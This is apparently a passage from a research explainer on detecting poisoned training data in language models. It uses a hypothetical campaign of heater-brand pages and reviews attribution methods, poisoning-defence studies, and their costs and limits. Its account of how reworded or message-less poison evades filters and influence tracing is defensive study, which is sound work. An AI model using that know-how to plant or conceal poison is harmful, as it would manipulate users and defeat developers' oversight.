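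In a more successful campaign, the individual scores would also add up to far less than the campaign's total effect. Suppose that each page adds 0.02 to the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model recommends Brand A, and that the log-odds would otherwise be zero. The 250 pages add 5 in total, so p is 99.3%. Removing one page lowers p by 0.013 percentage points, so the 250 individual scores add up to only 3.3 points. Removing all the pages would lower p by 49.3 points.

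Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this situation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented facts. Each fact was that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and it appeared in 1 to 50 documents with different wording and examples. They then used several methods to search for the documents behind the model's answers. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the recall of one well-known method, TRAK, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of another, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost nothing.

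Yu and colleagues mostly blame the way these methods score a document. Only a few tokens in each document carry the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The ordinary loss makes this worse because each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model has learned to give "Brand A" a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so that token adds very little to the document's score and the surrounding description of a cold winter dominates.

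The proposed remedy is to drop this factor and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test of the simplest method, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading extras, keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30. Dropping the factor alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gain from both changes was 35 to 72 percentage points. This is encouraging for tracing reworded text, but the invented functions had unique names, so BM25 also found their documents easily. The heater pages would have to be distinguished from thousands of honest pages that use the same brand names. Some heater pages might also convey their claim through a whole story, so that no single word expresses it.

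### Scoring clusters instead of pages

If the campaign's pages are already in one semantic cluster, a developer could average their scores so that random errors partly cancel. Suppose that each campaign page's true influence is only a third of a standard deviation above that of ordinary pages. A single page would have to score about 6.4 standard deviations above the average to stand out from chance among 9.7 billion pages. Averaging 250 scores makes the random error √250, or 15.8, times smaller, so the cluster's score would be 5.3 of these smaller standard deviations above the average, which is about the level needed to stand out among 20 million clusters.

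This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the cluster contains only campaign pages. In practice, every cluster about heaters would probably influence an answer about heaters, so the useful comparison would be between clusters on the same subject, or between groups of sites within one cluster.

Averages of individual scores still miss the effect of removing all the documents together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of documents in a group, which is positive when both push the answer in the same direction. A group of 250 documents has 250 individual scores but 62,500 pairwise terms (counting both orders and each document with itself), so agreement within the group can matter a great deal. In tests on six combinations of small models and datasets, this estimate tracked the results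 of actual retraining much better than a plain sum of individual scores. *TraceGuard* similarly explains that poison works because harmless-looking examples can change a model if their gradients reinforce each other.

*Concept Influence* (2026) comes closest to using clusters in practice. It clusters training data by meaning and estimates how much each cluster contributes to a model's misaligned behaviour. But nobody seems to have tested cluster scores on a planted campaign of reworded documents, in fine-tuning or in pretraining.

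### Tests on poisoned fine-tuning data

Researchers have used influence scores to look for poison in much smaller datasets. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, tested poison that changes opinions without a trigger, so their experiment is a useful parallel to the heater campaign. They added 50 examples slanted against Joe Biden and 50 slanted against abortion to an instruction dataset, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on it. The model became clearly more negative on both subjects.

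The method compares gradients at 100 points during training and uses the full spread of the results, so it can detect an example that matters only occasionally. For Biden, the top 20% of examples by influence contained more than 60% of the poison, compared with 44% for an older method that uses averages. Only the new method gave a high rank to a story about Biden's childhood that turned negative towards the end. A reader could easily have missed its slant, as with the parenting story about heaters.

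Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built a full defence for models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned nine models on sets of up to 30,000 pairs of documents and summaries, drawn from six collections. An attacker had altered some of the summaries to reverse the document's sentiment, insert abuse, change a fact or add a social bias. The defence works in three stages:

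1. Estimate each pair's influence on the model's performance on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the top 20%.
2. Check these pairs for signs of tampering, for example by testing whether the summary contradicts its document.
3. Train the model further in the opposite direction on the flagged pairs, so that it unlearns them.

With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. After the second stage, 86% to 96% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. The reported recall of 84% to 94% must refer only to the poison that reached the second stage, because it is higher than the share that the first stage let through. Multiplying the two gives an overall recall of roughly 60% to 80%. When the attacker anticipated the defence, recall fell from a reported 90% to 74%. Unlearning removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases and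 hardly affected the quality of other summaries.

These are good results for a small dataset with a lot of poison, but they wouldn't carry over to a web corpus. A fifth of the pairs contained about 80% of the poison, which is a fourfold concentration. In the Olmo 3 pool, the same concentration would put 200 of the 250 heater pages in the top 1.9 billion pages, or one in 9.7 million, compared with one in 39 million across the whole pool. Much of the detection also depended on the second stage, which compared each summary with its original document, and a web page about heaters has no such original.

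### Poison with no visible common message

Both search and clustering rely on the poisoned documents having something in common that a reader or an embedding model could recognise, but some poisoned documents don't. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) showed that indirect poisoning can teach a model a planted response that appears in none of its training documents. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poison that filters failed to remove even when the defender knew how it had got into the data.

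Influence estimation could help in principle, because it estimates a document's effect on the model rather than judging its content. But the scores would be hard to confirm, because an investigator would see nothing wrong with the top-ranked documents.

### What tracing costs and when it comes too late

TrackStar's index of compressed gradients takes 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. At the same rate, the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool would need about 2,300 terabytes, roughly 17 times as much as long embeddings of the same pages. Calculating the gradients also takes about as much computing as training on every page once more. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a separate gradient for each document. The method trains one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it,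 then compares how well the two copies predict each document. It still requires running the whole corpus through both copies for each behaviour under investigation.

A developer could avoid most of this computation by using ordinary search to retrieve 10,000 pages about heaters, about a millionth of the pool, and calculating influence only for those. That would miss any influential page that never mentions heaters.

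Tracing also starts only after the developer has paid for the training run, when the model may already be advising people on which heater to buy. Deleting the poisoned pages will help the next model, but the current one needs retraining or unlearning. Even retraining may not be enough if the developer removes only the obvious sources. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact, and many that mentioned a rarer part alone, accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could apparently still guess many answers from other text.

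Checking the base model for odd preferences, before instruction tuning and release, would make them easier to notice and trace. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the shift towards the planted brand was much larger at that stage.

Tracing depends on records that the developer must save in advance. Search requires the exact text that the model trained on, along with each page's address and crawl date. Influence estimation also requires the model's parameters, and some methods require snapshots from throughout training. At two bytes per parameter, a hundred snapshots would take up about 1.6 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model and 200 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Outside investigators can trace behaviour this way only for open models such as the Olmo series, because most companies keep their training data private.
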